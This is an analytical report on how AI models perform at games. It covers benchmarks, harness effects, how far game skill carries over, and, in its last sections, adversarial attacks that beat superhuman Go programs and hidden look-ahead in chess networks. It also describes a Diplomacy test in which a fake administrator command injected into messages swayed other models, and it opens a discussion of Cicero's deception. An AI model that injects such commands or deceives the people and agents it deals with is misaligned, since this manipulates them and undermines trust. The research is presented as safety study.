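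Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that three leading models' scores in Earthborne Rangers stayed flat over 30 playthroughs, far below an expert's 20 objectives. The models repeatedly chased objectives without first dealing with nearby threats, so they took more "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue a round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 a round and got fewer than eight. They also tried few different decks, although the choice of deck can double the best possible score.

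Epoch AI gave the models a guide with all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. This added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking could not be the whole problem. Epoch AI took the results as evidence that AI systems were still fairly limited by what they had encountered in training, but warned that different tools or prompts might lead to better play.

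Within months, however, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, by building its play around one very powerful card. The rules allowed this, and the best human player in Epoch AI's tests had done it too. But the card let players skip much of the planning the benchmark was supposed to measure, so Epoch AI banned it in September. Earlier models had used the card without discovering how strong it was, and the ban made little difference to the ones Epoch AI retested.

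Epoch AI separates learning from initial skill by comparing a model's score after eight practice playthroughs with its score without practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that in July the gains from practice were close to zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one experimental setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. Later in 2026, Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* named Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

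The comparison with people comes from 13 players who completed a paid trial in the summer of 2026. A person can play a game for the first time only once, so Epoch AI compared each player's first two playthroughs with their last two. This may exaggerate how much people learned, because they knew that their early games would not count. If so, the gap between the models and people is even smaller than Epoch AI measured.

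Nobody outside the companies knows why the newer models learn better. They may take better notes, or their developers may have trained them on more games of this kind. Although the flat scores in July accurately described three models, they were a poor basis for predicting what models would do by the end of the year.

### How much the harness contributes

A model's game score also depends on its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and view of the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games that come without instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that this result used OpenAI's own harness, which preserves the model's reasoning from one step to the next. With the benchmark's default harness, Astra scored 62.7% and the test cost more to run.

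The 99.9% score is the better estimate of what Astra can do, because a company using the model for real work would probably let it keep its reasoning. The lower score is fairer for comparing Astra with models that ran in the default harness.

*General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much different parts of a harness contribute. It tested 13 models on Sokoban, Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush, and ten of them played with and without help. A perception module turned the board into text, such as a list of box and wall positions. A memory module recorded recent moves and prompted the model to reflect on the last one.

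Without this help, the ten models' average result in Tetris, 2048 and Candy Crush was no better than random play, though a few did well. With it, their average was 2.8 standard deviations above random play. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 1.3 without help, 1.3 with memory and 5.3 with perception. The model could evidently plan several pushes ahead, but only when it had help reading the board. Someone who saw only the 1.3 might have concluded that it could not plan.

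Even a minor setting can change a model's score. When a long game fills the space a model has for text, the harness condenses the earlier part into a summary. Epoch AI found that summarizing sooner raised GPT-5.5's score on EBR-bench by 13.3 percentage points and lowered Claude Fable 5's by 11.9. Together, these changes shifted the gap between the two models by about five of the game's 21 objectives.

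Researchers disagree about how much help a harness should give. Generality Labs, which audited EBR-bench for Epoch AI, suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly, because the notes often contained contradictions. Epoch AI declined, arguing that keeping useful notes is part of the ability it wants to measure. Its approach better predicts how a model will behave with little support, while the auditors' approach would come closer to measuring the most a model can learn.

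Language models may be becoming less dependent on handmade harnesses. In January 2026, Kenny thought a language model would win NetHack only with a carefully handmade one. GPT-6 Astra later won with a harness it wrote itself, and Kenny never read the code.

### Measuring whether scores go together

Studies of whether game scores track other abilities usually report a rank correlation. Spearman's ρ compares the order of the models on two tests, such as a game test and a coding test, and ignores the size of the gaps between the models' scores.

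| Model | Rank in the game | Rank in coding | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

With n models and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of the squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here the sum is 4 and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0 on average. Five models can be ranked in 120 orders, and eight of those would give 0.8 or more, so unrelated tests would agree this well about 7% of the time.

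The same measure shows how much a harness can reorder models. In Zhang and colleagues' published averages, the ten models' ranks with the harness correlate with their ranks without it at 0.87 in Candy Crush, 0.75 in 2048 and only 0.53 in Tetris. Some of the reordering is luck, since most models played each game only three times. But a study that links Tetris scores to another ability could still reach a different answer with a different harness.

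### Strong agreement across a wide range of models

GENSTRAT has the strongest evidence that skill at one game predicts skill at others. Shadarevian and colleagues had 12 models play 40,412 matches across 50 invented games. They estimated each model's strength from the chips it won, adjusting for its opponents' strength. GPT-6 Astra came first, at 0.72 chips a game above average, and Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, came last, at 2.56 chips below average. They then checked whether these ratings predicted results in games that were not used to calculate them.

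| Games predicted | Rank correlation with the original ratings |
|---|---|
| Ten new betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten generated games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other kinds, one at a time | 0.66 to 0.88 |
| The same six games, averaged | 0.95 |

The six games of other kinds were three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation. Averaging them gives a higher correlation than any single game does because good and bad luck in separate games partly cancel out. The ratings also predicted results against opponents that were not language models. When models played against fixed programs whose strategies they knew, each extra chip of rating corresponded to about one extra chip of winnings.

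All these games ran on the same software, which gave models a written rulebook and a menu of legal moves, so some of the agreement may reflect how well models follow that format. The market and the negotiation in this study were also short games with fixed rules, though they sound like practical work. The results show that a model's skill carries over between games of this kind, but they are weaker evidence about whether a good player would also be a good programmer or analyst.

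The overall ratings also hide differences between games. The variation in models' game-specific strength was about a third as large as the variation in their overall strength. Without Llama 3.3 70B, it was about two thirds as large, though this estimate is uncertain. Including one very weak model can make a single ranking look more useful for choosing among good models than it is.

### Weak agreement among the leaders

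In the StarSkirmish results, by contrast, McPheeters reports a rank correlation of only 0.26 between the nine models' StarCraft scores and the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general ranking that combines several tests. GPT-6 Astra ranked first in StarCraft but tied for fourth of the nine on the index. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the result does not show that StarCraft scores and index scores are unrelated.

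The StarSkirmish results differ from GENSTRAT's partly because GENSTRAT tested a wider range of models. For example, suppose three new models all beat three old ones at both playing and programming, but within each trio the programming ranking is the reverse of the playing ranking. The rank correlation between the two skills is then 0.54 across all six models and −1 among the three new ones. GENSTRAT's models ranged from Llama 3.3 70B to GPT-6 Astra, while the nine in StarSkirmish all came from the current ranges of four leading companies.

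In September, *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) reported that StarCraft scores from an earlier round of StarSkirmish correlated strongly with scores on four public coding benchmarks. By October, the StarCraft scores still tracked two of them, a set of programming-olympiad problems and a collection of unusual machine-learning tasks, but their correlation with a third, Terminal-Bench, had weakened. McPheeters suggests that companies have begun tuning their models for the best-known benchmarks, so scores on those tests have diverged from scores on less familiar ones.

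That is possible, but much else changed between the two rounds. All the models used the same harness in September, while each used its own company's harness in October. McPheeters also replaced some models, raised the reasoning effort and changed the scoring. Any of these changes could have reordered models with close scores. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, was only two points away from two other models, while the best and worst of its five attempts were 18 points apart.

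Other comparisons also suggest that game scores are a poor guide to small differences between top models. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, but Astra was clearly ahead at StarCraft. Claude Fable 5.1 was also well behind Astra at StarCraft, although the two roughly tied when Epoch AI tested them on tasks from its own office work. In GENSTRAT, Fable 5.1 finished level with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from the spring, though Fable had faced too few opponents for a precise rating.

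Comparing game scores with the Epoch Capabilities Index is also slightly circular, because the index itself includes game tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists chess puzzles, EBR-bench and BALROG (a collection of games) among its 59 benchmarks. Three tests out of 59 cannot produce a strong correlation by themselves, but a clean comparison would leave them out.

### Why a correlation need not mean a shared skill

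Language models could improve at games and programming together even if the two had no skill in common. A company that spends more on a model usually makes it larger, trains it longer and gives it more varied data, which raises nearly every score. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, the taller ones know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age.

Zhang and colleagues compared eight models' game scores with their scores on 20 other benchmarks. Sokoban scores correlated with mathematics and coding scores, while Tetris and 2048 scores correlated with scores on pattern recognition tests. But three of the eight models scored zero at Sokoban even with the harness, and the other five were all reasoning models like o1, whose training also improves mathematics and coding. The Sokoban correlation may therefore mostly reflect the difference between two generations of models.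 The study also compared 80 pairs of games and benchmarks, so a few correlations would probably have looked strong by chance.

A partial correlation tries to remove a common cause. If A is a game score, B is another score and C is general capability, then

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²) × (1 − r_BC²))

where r_AB is the correlation between A and B, and so on. Suppose the game and the other test each correlate with general capability at 0.8. If they correlate with each other at 0.64, the top line is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8, or zero, so general capability explains the whole link. If they correlate at 0.9, the partial correlation is 0.26/0.36, or about 0.72, and something else must connect them.

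Shadarevian and colleagues did this for their six games of other kinds. They measured general capability with LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The partial rank correlation was 0.90, so the betting games predicted the other games much better than LMArena alone would explain. This points to an ability that matters especially in strategic games. With only ten models, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. LMArena is also an imperfect measure, since people may prefer a friendly answer to a clever one. Any general capability that the votes miss stays in the partial correlation and looks like skill at games.

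Researchers could get more convincing evidence by training one copy of a model on games and another for equally long on something else, then testing both on unrelated tasks. If the game-trained copy improved more, size and spending could not be the reason, because both would be the same for the two copies.

### What a general model's result adds

Unlike Deep Blue, GPT-6 Astra can also write software and answer questions about medicine, so its abilities were already known to be broad when it won NetHack. The win shows that they extend to making thousands of connected decisions in a game for which, as far as anyone knows, it had no special training. It doesn't show that such games require general intelligence, since a program that can only play Slay the Spire still wins that game far more often.

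Improvement at an unfamiliar game, such as the gains on EBR-bench, is better evidence about general capability than another victory at chess would be, because a worker in a new job also has to learn from a few attempts. AlphaZero could not do this. However, the EBR-bench gains come from one game with fixed rules and a clear list of objectives, and the scores do not measure whether a model deceived anyone or escalated a conflict to get them.

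A general model's failures at games are harder to interpret than those of a specialist system. AlphaStar's developers had spent years trying to win at StarCraft, so its weaknesses were evidence of the limits of their methods. A general model may fail because it misreads the screen, because its harness discards useful notes, or because its developers never cared about the game.

If developers start training models on a game, a high score will once again show mainly that a model can master a task it has practised. Epoch AI thought in July that focused training could plausibly raise scores on Earthborne Rangers. StarSkirmish already invites companies, on its website, to ask about a reinforcement learning version of its StarCraft test.

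## Why has skill at games carried over so poorly, and when does it carry over?

A game program can practise as much as its designers' budget allows, towards a goal they define. A person becomes a champion with far less practice, using abilities that also help with other things. Skill at a game is therefore good evidence that a person can learn other subjects, but poor evidence that a program can. The methods used in the winning programs have carried over best to problems that resemble games, such as formal proof, where a computer can check every attempt. Language models gained their broad abilities in a different way, and their success has refuted several of the sceptics' other arguments.

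### Why a champion program is unlike a champion player

Rodney Brooks (2017), a roboticist and former director of MIT's main AI laboratory, argued that people confuse performance with competence. If a stranger in a foreign city gives clear directions, we assume they also know how to pay for the bus. Such guesses are usually right about people, so we make them about machines too. In another of his examples, anyone who can describe a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby could play. In 2017 a program could label the photo correctly but could not answer either question.

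Brooks pointed out that AlphaGo and Deep Blue could not adapt to a small change in the rules of their games, as a good human player can.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) explains why skill at a game suggests general ability in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used general abilities to learn it. Developers can instead give a machine skill by building in knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue's 8,000 features, or by supplying enormous amounts of practice, as OpenAI did with 45,000 years of Dota 2. Chollet calls this "buying" skill.

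To show how far practice alone could go, Chollet imagined a simple program that stores situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action from the most similar stored one. The program hardly generalises, but with enough stored situations it could master any video game, because developers can generate as many as they need. Real game networks, such as AlphaGo Zero's, generalise better than this, but we cannot tell from a win alone how much of a program's skill comes from generalising and how much from practising similar situations.

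### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet therefore proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills, rather than how skilled it is. In simplified form, its efficiency on one task is

efficiency = skill × difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

and its intelligence is the average over a range of tasks. Generalising is difficult when the test situations differ greatly from those the system has practised.

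Suppose two systems reach the same skill, scored as 1, at the same unfamiliar game. Each starts with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience and the other needs 990. Dividing skill by the sum of knowledge and experience gives efficiencies of 1/20 and 1/1,000, so the faster learner is 50 times as efficient, even though a match between them would end in a tie.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, so Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count.

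ARC also has weaknesses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Developers can also get a good score by using more computing power. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published in March, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. GPT-6 Astra later scored an impressive 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but on Chollet's definition the score means little unless we know how much related practice the model had in training.

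### Was each victory a first step?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to treating every improvement in AI as progress towards general intelligence. He called this mistake the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

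The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, applied the argument to three systems that people had called first steps: Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3. She was right about the first two, since today's general models owe little to Deep Blue's search or Watson's way of scoring answers. But GPT-3 was a step towards broader ability, because later models build on the same kind of training on text.

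The first-step argument applied equally to all three systems, so nobody could have used it to identify the exception. It shows that early success does not guarantee later success, but it does not show that a line of research will fail. Breadth was a better clue, because GPT-3 could already do many tasks that nobody had trained it for, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

Dreyfus expected common sense to be the main obstacle, and he originally criticized programs that followed explicit rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus contrast that logic-based school of AI with another that used statistics and was modeled on the brain. Language models belong to the statistical school, so their success does not show that Dreyfus was wrong about rule-based programs. Their success is stronger evidence against Mitchell, who extended the argument to neural networks.

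### What makes a game tractable

These arguments explain why a winning program may be narrow, but not why its methods work on some new problems and fail on others. Games have five features that make learning by trial and error much easier:

- an exact simulator, meaning a program that computes what each action leads to
- free retries after a failure
- a clear reward
- rules that stay fixed
- a known set of possible actions

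Each of the three tasks in the table gets 1 point for each feature it has and ½ point for each it partly has. The scores are rough judgements.

| Feature | Go | Formal proof in Lean | Running a business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact simulator | Yes | Yes; Lean computes the result of every step | No; nobody can simulate customers and rivals exactly |
| Free retries | Yes | Yes; a failed proof costs only computing time | No; a failed product costs money and trust |
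| Clear reward | Yes | Yes, once someone has stated the theorem | Partly; profit is a number, but it arrives late and depends on luck |
| Fixed rules | Yes | Yes | No; laws, tastes and competitors change |
| Known actions | Yes | Partly; the types of step are known, but each can take endless forms | No; a company can invent a new product |
| Total | 5 | 4½ | ½ |

Game methods reached formal proof first, with AlphaProof, because a program called Lean can check whether a proof is correct. A company has no comparable way to check its decisions, and even its goal is difficult to describe.

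Games allow far more retries than real-world tasks such as pricing or driving. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second against itself for three days. A company that tried a new price every week would complete 2,600 trials in 50 years, and its market would have changed long before then. *Lab vs. Life* makes a similar comparison with driving. AlphaZero needed three hours of training to play chess better than any human, while Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about 20 years and had to pass slow field trials at every stage.

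Games can also give more useful feedback. The Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Eric Jang* contrasts AlphaGo with language models. AlphaGo's search gives its network a better move to learn from at every turn. A language model trained by simple reinforcement learning may write more than 100,000 tokens before its answer is graded, and the training method must then separate the tokens that helped from those that didn't. In a business, the result may come years later and depend on thousands of decisions by many people.

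The list fits the record well, but such a list is easy to draw up after seeing the results. However, researchers had identified the most important feature beforehand. In 2018, six years before AlphaProof, Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms, said in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* that all the famous game results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world".

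The list is incomplete, however. Formal proof scores almost as high on it as Go, yet AlphaProof came nearly seven years after AlphaGo Zero. One reason is that in Go, self-play always supplies an opponent of the right strength. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that whenever a program discovers something, "your opponent immediately uses it against you". Mathematics has no such opponent, so AlphaProof had to start from human problems and proofs.

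Data can also replace a simulator. In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) says a problem suits AI when it has a huge number of possible solutions, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate simulator. AlphaFold had about 170,000 known protein structures instead of an exact simulator, and language models had human writing. The five features therefore predict where methods from games will work, which is a much narrower range of problems than AI as a whole will work on.

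### How much room is there above human skill?

Game victories may also mislead by suggesting that machines will outperform people by as much everywhere else. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue this in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They think that machines dominate chess because people calculate slowly, and that few real tasks depend so heavily on speed. Chollet made a related point to Quanta Magazine in 2018, warning against overestimating game victories because "humans are not very good at games".

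Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that luck limits what anyone can achieve at many tasks. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple tools. The Brier score shows how luck limits a forecaster. If an event has a true probability p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

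p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning. A perfect forecaster says 70% and expects a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.21, because the result is still uncertain. A good human forecaster who says 60% expects 0.22. A perfect machine could improve on that person by only 0.01, whereas a chess program can win nearly every game.

The usual reply is that expert human performance covers only a small part of the possible range, so machines often pass through it quickly. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol five months after it beat Fan Hui. *AI is not normal technology*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor, uses the history of chess to illustrate how their argument may age. Progress has been slower in other games. Stratego programs took about three years to get from expert level to beating the world champion, and no StarCraft program has clearly passed the best players since AlphaStar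 reached professional level in 2019.

Both sides could be right, because they are describing different things. A machine might go from average to expert forecasting within a year and then improve very little, because luck limits its accuracy as it limits that of human experts. In chess, a machine can keep improving after it passes the experts.

Forecasting is the better test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view because they made a specific prediction about it. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best AI systems would score about 31 in July 2026, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters, and would draw level about six months later. *AI is not normal technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be, which is premature for forecasting. A clear and lasting lead over teams of trained people would refute the forecasting prediction,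 but a tie with the best individuals, though a remarkable achievement, would be consistent with it.

The prediction about persuasion is harder to test because it concerns getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some experiments measure only whether people believe a claim, while others measure whether they will donate a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do anyway.

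Mathematics is a stronger counterexample, because it leaves as much room above human skill as chess does. Luck does not limit how good a proof can be, and the results of 2026 show that people had left a great deal undiscovered. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* suggests that the human brain handles chess patterns fairly well, but that computers gain an advantage by exploring thousands of continuations. Research mathematics may be similar, since 10,000 AI agents can pursue different ideas at once.

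### What the sceptics did not expect

General models can now do many things that sceptics used as examples of what AI lacked.

| Claim | Author and date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No program understands a one-page program as well as a student after a month of lessons | Brooks, 2017 | Overtaken; general models find and fix faults in unfamiliar programs |
| Programs that label photos cannot answer simple questions about Frisbees | Brooks, 2017 | Overtaken; general models can do both |
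| The ideas in AlphaZero may not generalise readily | Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist, 2018 | Largely right; they needed years of adaptation and work best where a computer can check the result |
| AlphaGo and AlphaZero have no known use outside board games | Chollet, 2019 | Overtaken; their successors compress video and prove theorems |
| The skills needed for charades are far beyond AI | Mitchell, 2021 | Partly overtaken; models handle the language, but acting out a clue takes other skills |

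Brooks and Chollet accurately described the systems of their time, but anyone who took these examples as permanent limits on neural networks was wrong. Chollet allowed that later forms of deep learning might generalise better. The critic who thought AlphaStar's training could never produce causal reasoning was also wrong.

Chollet argued that more data would make a system like OpenAI Five better at its own task but no more general. The first claim has held up, and the second is true of more Dota 2 games, but training on text about almost everything did produce broad ability. A defender of Chollet could answer that developers had simply trained models in thousands of skills at once. That may explain much of what models do in translation or essay writing. It is less convincing for the proofs of 2026, because nobody had written those proofs for a model to copy.

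Brooks's warning still applies fully to narrow systems and partly to general ones. The GENSTRAT tests found that models' ratings in one set of games predicted their results in others. It is therefore too strong to say in general, as Mitchell does in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, that in AI, unlike in people, skill at one task does not predict skill at similar tasks. Mitchell does accept that AI has won gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad and helped to solve long-standing scientific problems.

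But a model can rank above its rivals and still make mistakes that no competent person would. Mitchell describes a word problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis one day, 58 the next, and twice the first day's number on the third, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis doesn't affect the answer, which is 190. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that every model they tested did substantially worse when problems included irrelevant details like this. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, but people who rely on a model still need to test it on the task they care about.

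Chollet's question about efficient learning also remains open. *Continual-ARC* (November 2026) gives AI agents a long series of ARC puzzles and measures how much feedback they need to solve each one. The notes and programs that agents had saved from earlier puzzles helped little or not at all on new kinds of puzzle. Training a model on a teacher's moves helped considerably more. The recent gains on Earthborne Rangers show that some models can learn from their own notes when they replay the same game. Applying those lessons to an unfamiliar task is harder, and for now it seems to depend more on how developers train a model than on what the model practises afterwards.

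## Did games foreshadow unreliable, deceptive or cheating AI?

Skill at games has mostly not carried over to other tasks, but flaws might. If a program fails because of its training rather than anything peculiar to Go or poker, general models trained in similar ways could fail in the same way, as the risk claim predicts.

Game programs gave early examples of AI that experts misread, that failed under attack, that misled people and that cheated, though researchers had already seen some of these failures elsewhere. The games were a better guide to the kinds of failure than to how often each would happen.

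### Moves that experts misread

During AlphaGo's first two games against Lee Sedol, some professionals thought that Lee was doing well at first and that the game later turned against him. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee had been slowly losing all along. AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, whatever the margin. Suppose one move gives a 90% chance of winning by half a point, and another gives an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. AlphaGo would play the first, though spectators may prefer the second because it surrounds more territory.

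Yudkowsky thought that people might fail to recognise a powerful plan even after seeing it. An 11th-century engineer shown a diagram of an air conditioner, for example, would not know enough physics to tell that it could cool a house. Yudkowsky also compared AlphaGo, which did not need an early lead, to an imaginary AI whose only goal was to make paperclips. That AI would make none until it had gained control of the matter around it, so anyone counting paperclips would see nothing wrong until too late. He added that AlphaGo was probably not hiding its strength, since it had no model of people and played as if its opponent were another AlphaGo.

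After Lee won the fourth game, Yudkowsky partly retracted the argument. He conceded that the games might have looked close because of a quirk in AlphaGo's search method, not because it played too well for people to follow. He still thought his points held for chess, where programs had long been far stronger than people.

General models have since produced work that is hard for people to follow. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Michael Rubinstein (November 2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted five days later. Computer checks let mathematicians trust the result before they understood it. Nobody has such a checker for a business plan or a military strategy, where Yudkowsky's concern would matter more.

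Yudkowsky's lesson about patience has not been similarly confirmed, but his later description of AlphaGo as "superhuman with bugs" fits today's models well. Models that can prove famous conjectures still lose most of their runs at the hardest level of Slay the Spire. But Yudkowsky described AlphaGo this way only after it had surprised him, and he hoped that general AI would never go through such a stage.

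### A hidden weakness in superhuman Go programs

Yudkowsky expected the uncertainty about Go to clear up within a few years, once people had superhuman programs without AlphaGo's bugs. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was certainly superhuman by 2022. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to beat it almost every time.

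The adversary, a second program, learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of against itself. It trained only on its own moves, so it learned to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It could check what KataGo's network would play in any position but had no access to the numbers inside the network. Training began with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

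The first adversary tricked KataGo's network into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this attack with a simple rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained a new adversary, which lured KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

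More search helped KataGo, but not enough.

| KataGo's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

With 4,096 search steps per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer.

The adversary beat KataGo despite playing Go badly and being trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, although they would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game.

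People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat any opponent. Other players have used the attack against several other leading programs. In these ring positions, a person who thinks they can see the program's mistake would be right, although Yudkowsky had written that a person who thinks this about AlphaGo is almost certainly wrong.

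KataGo's developers responded by adding ring positions to its training, which made it nearly immune to the original adversary but not to new ones. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions and tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

| Defended program | Search steps per move | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
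|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same training continued, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same training continued, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, against an attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |

Training the separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat that version too. Self-play is therefore the most likely remaining cause of the weakness. A program that only plays against itself may never encounter the unusual positions that would expose a mistaken rule of thumb.

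Attackers won less often than in 2022 against defended versions that used a lot of search, but each defence worked mainly against the attacks it had trained on. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and a person who had learned to defend against one could easily defend against the others.

Researchers knew about this type of weakness before they found it in Go. By 2014 they knew that tiny changes to a picture could make an image classifier mislabel it. The Go results showed that a system can be far better than people and still have the problem, even in a game with few legal moves and an opponent who is always trying to win. AlphaStar's league training was meant to expose such weaknesses, but people still found habits to exploit.

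Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model ignore its instructions or training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, tested one in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then move their armies at the same time. In the test position, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy. The model playing Turkey could add a fake administrator's command to its messages, ordering the recipient to obey. The command softened the recipient's attitude to Turkey in 31% of cases, even though the game's rules gave it no force. All the recipients were copies of Mistral-Small, a small model from 2025, so this rate does not describe today's leading models. The failure still resembles the one in Go, where a system also performs well on ordinary inputs but fails on unusual ones designed to defeat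 it.

### Planning inside a network that does not search

KataGo's search is easy to see because programmers wrote it. A neural network might also learn to look ahead internally. This would matter for safety because people could not rule out planning just by checking that a system had no search code.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. The researchers studied its network without tree search, so that it processed each position once and suggested a move. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, so that simple rules of thumb were unlikely to be enough.

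The network stores separate information for each square of the board. In each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues replaced one square's information with information from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the right move. The square where the player would move a piece on their next turn, after the opponent's reply, mattered far more than it should have if the network were considering only the current position. Replacing that square's information in one middle layer lowered the natural logarithm of the odds of the right move by an average of 1.88, which would reduce a 50% chance to 13%. Replacing the information for the most important of the other, unrelated squares lowered it by only 0.55, which would reduce a 50% chance to 37%.

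The researchers also trained a simple program to predict the player's move after the current one from the network's internal activity. It correctly predicted the square where the piece would land 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they used a copy of the network with random settings. The network had therefore computed that later move before choosing the current one.

Jenner and colleagues had studied only difficult puzzles, and only one line of play in each. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network could use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines, although this depended heavily on the position.

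A network that has found a good move may still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final layer chose another. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in a forced checkmate. In 97% of them, the part of the network that estimates winning chances rated the position after the right move higher.

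The last layers seemed to favour safe, quiet moves over sacrifices, which is sensible in most positions. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network away from this preference, it played the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In a safety test, too, a model that gives a poor answer may have computed a better one internally, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

Chess networks are small and specialised, and Jenner and colleagues warned against drawing immediate conclusions about language models from them. In 2025, however, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a modest form of planning in one of the company's language models, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, it often had a rhyme in mind for the end of the second line before it began that line. When the researchers suppressed the planned word,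 the model wrote a line that led to a different word. This supports the chess finding that networks can learn to look ahead without a separate search program, but it is not evidence that they plan anything harmful.

### How Cicero decided what to promise

Chess players don't need to lie to carry out their plans. In Diplomacy, players need allies to make progress, but only one player can win outright, and promises aren't binding. Meta's Diplomacy program, Cicero, was therefore a much better test of deception than a poker program's bluffs.

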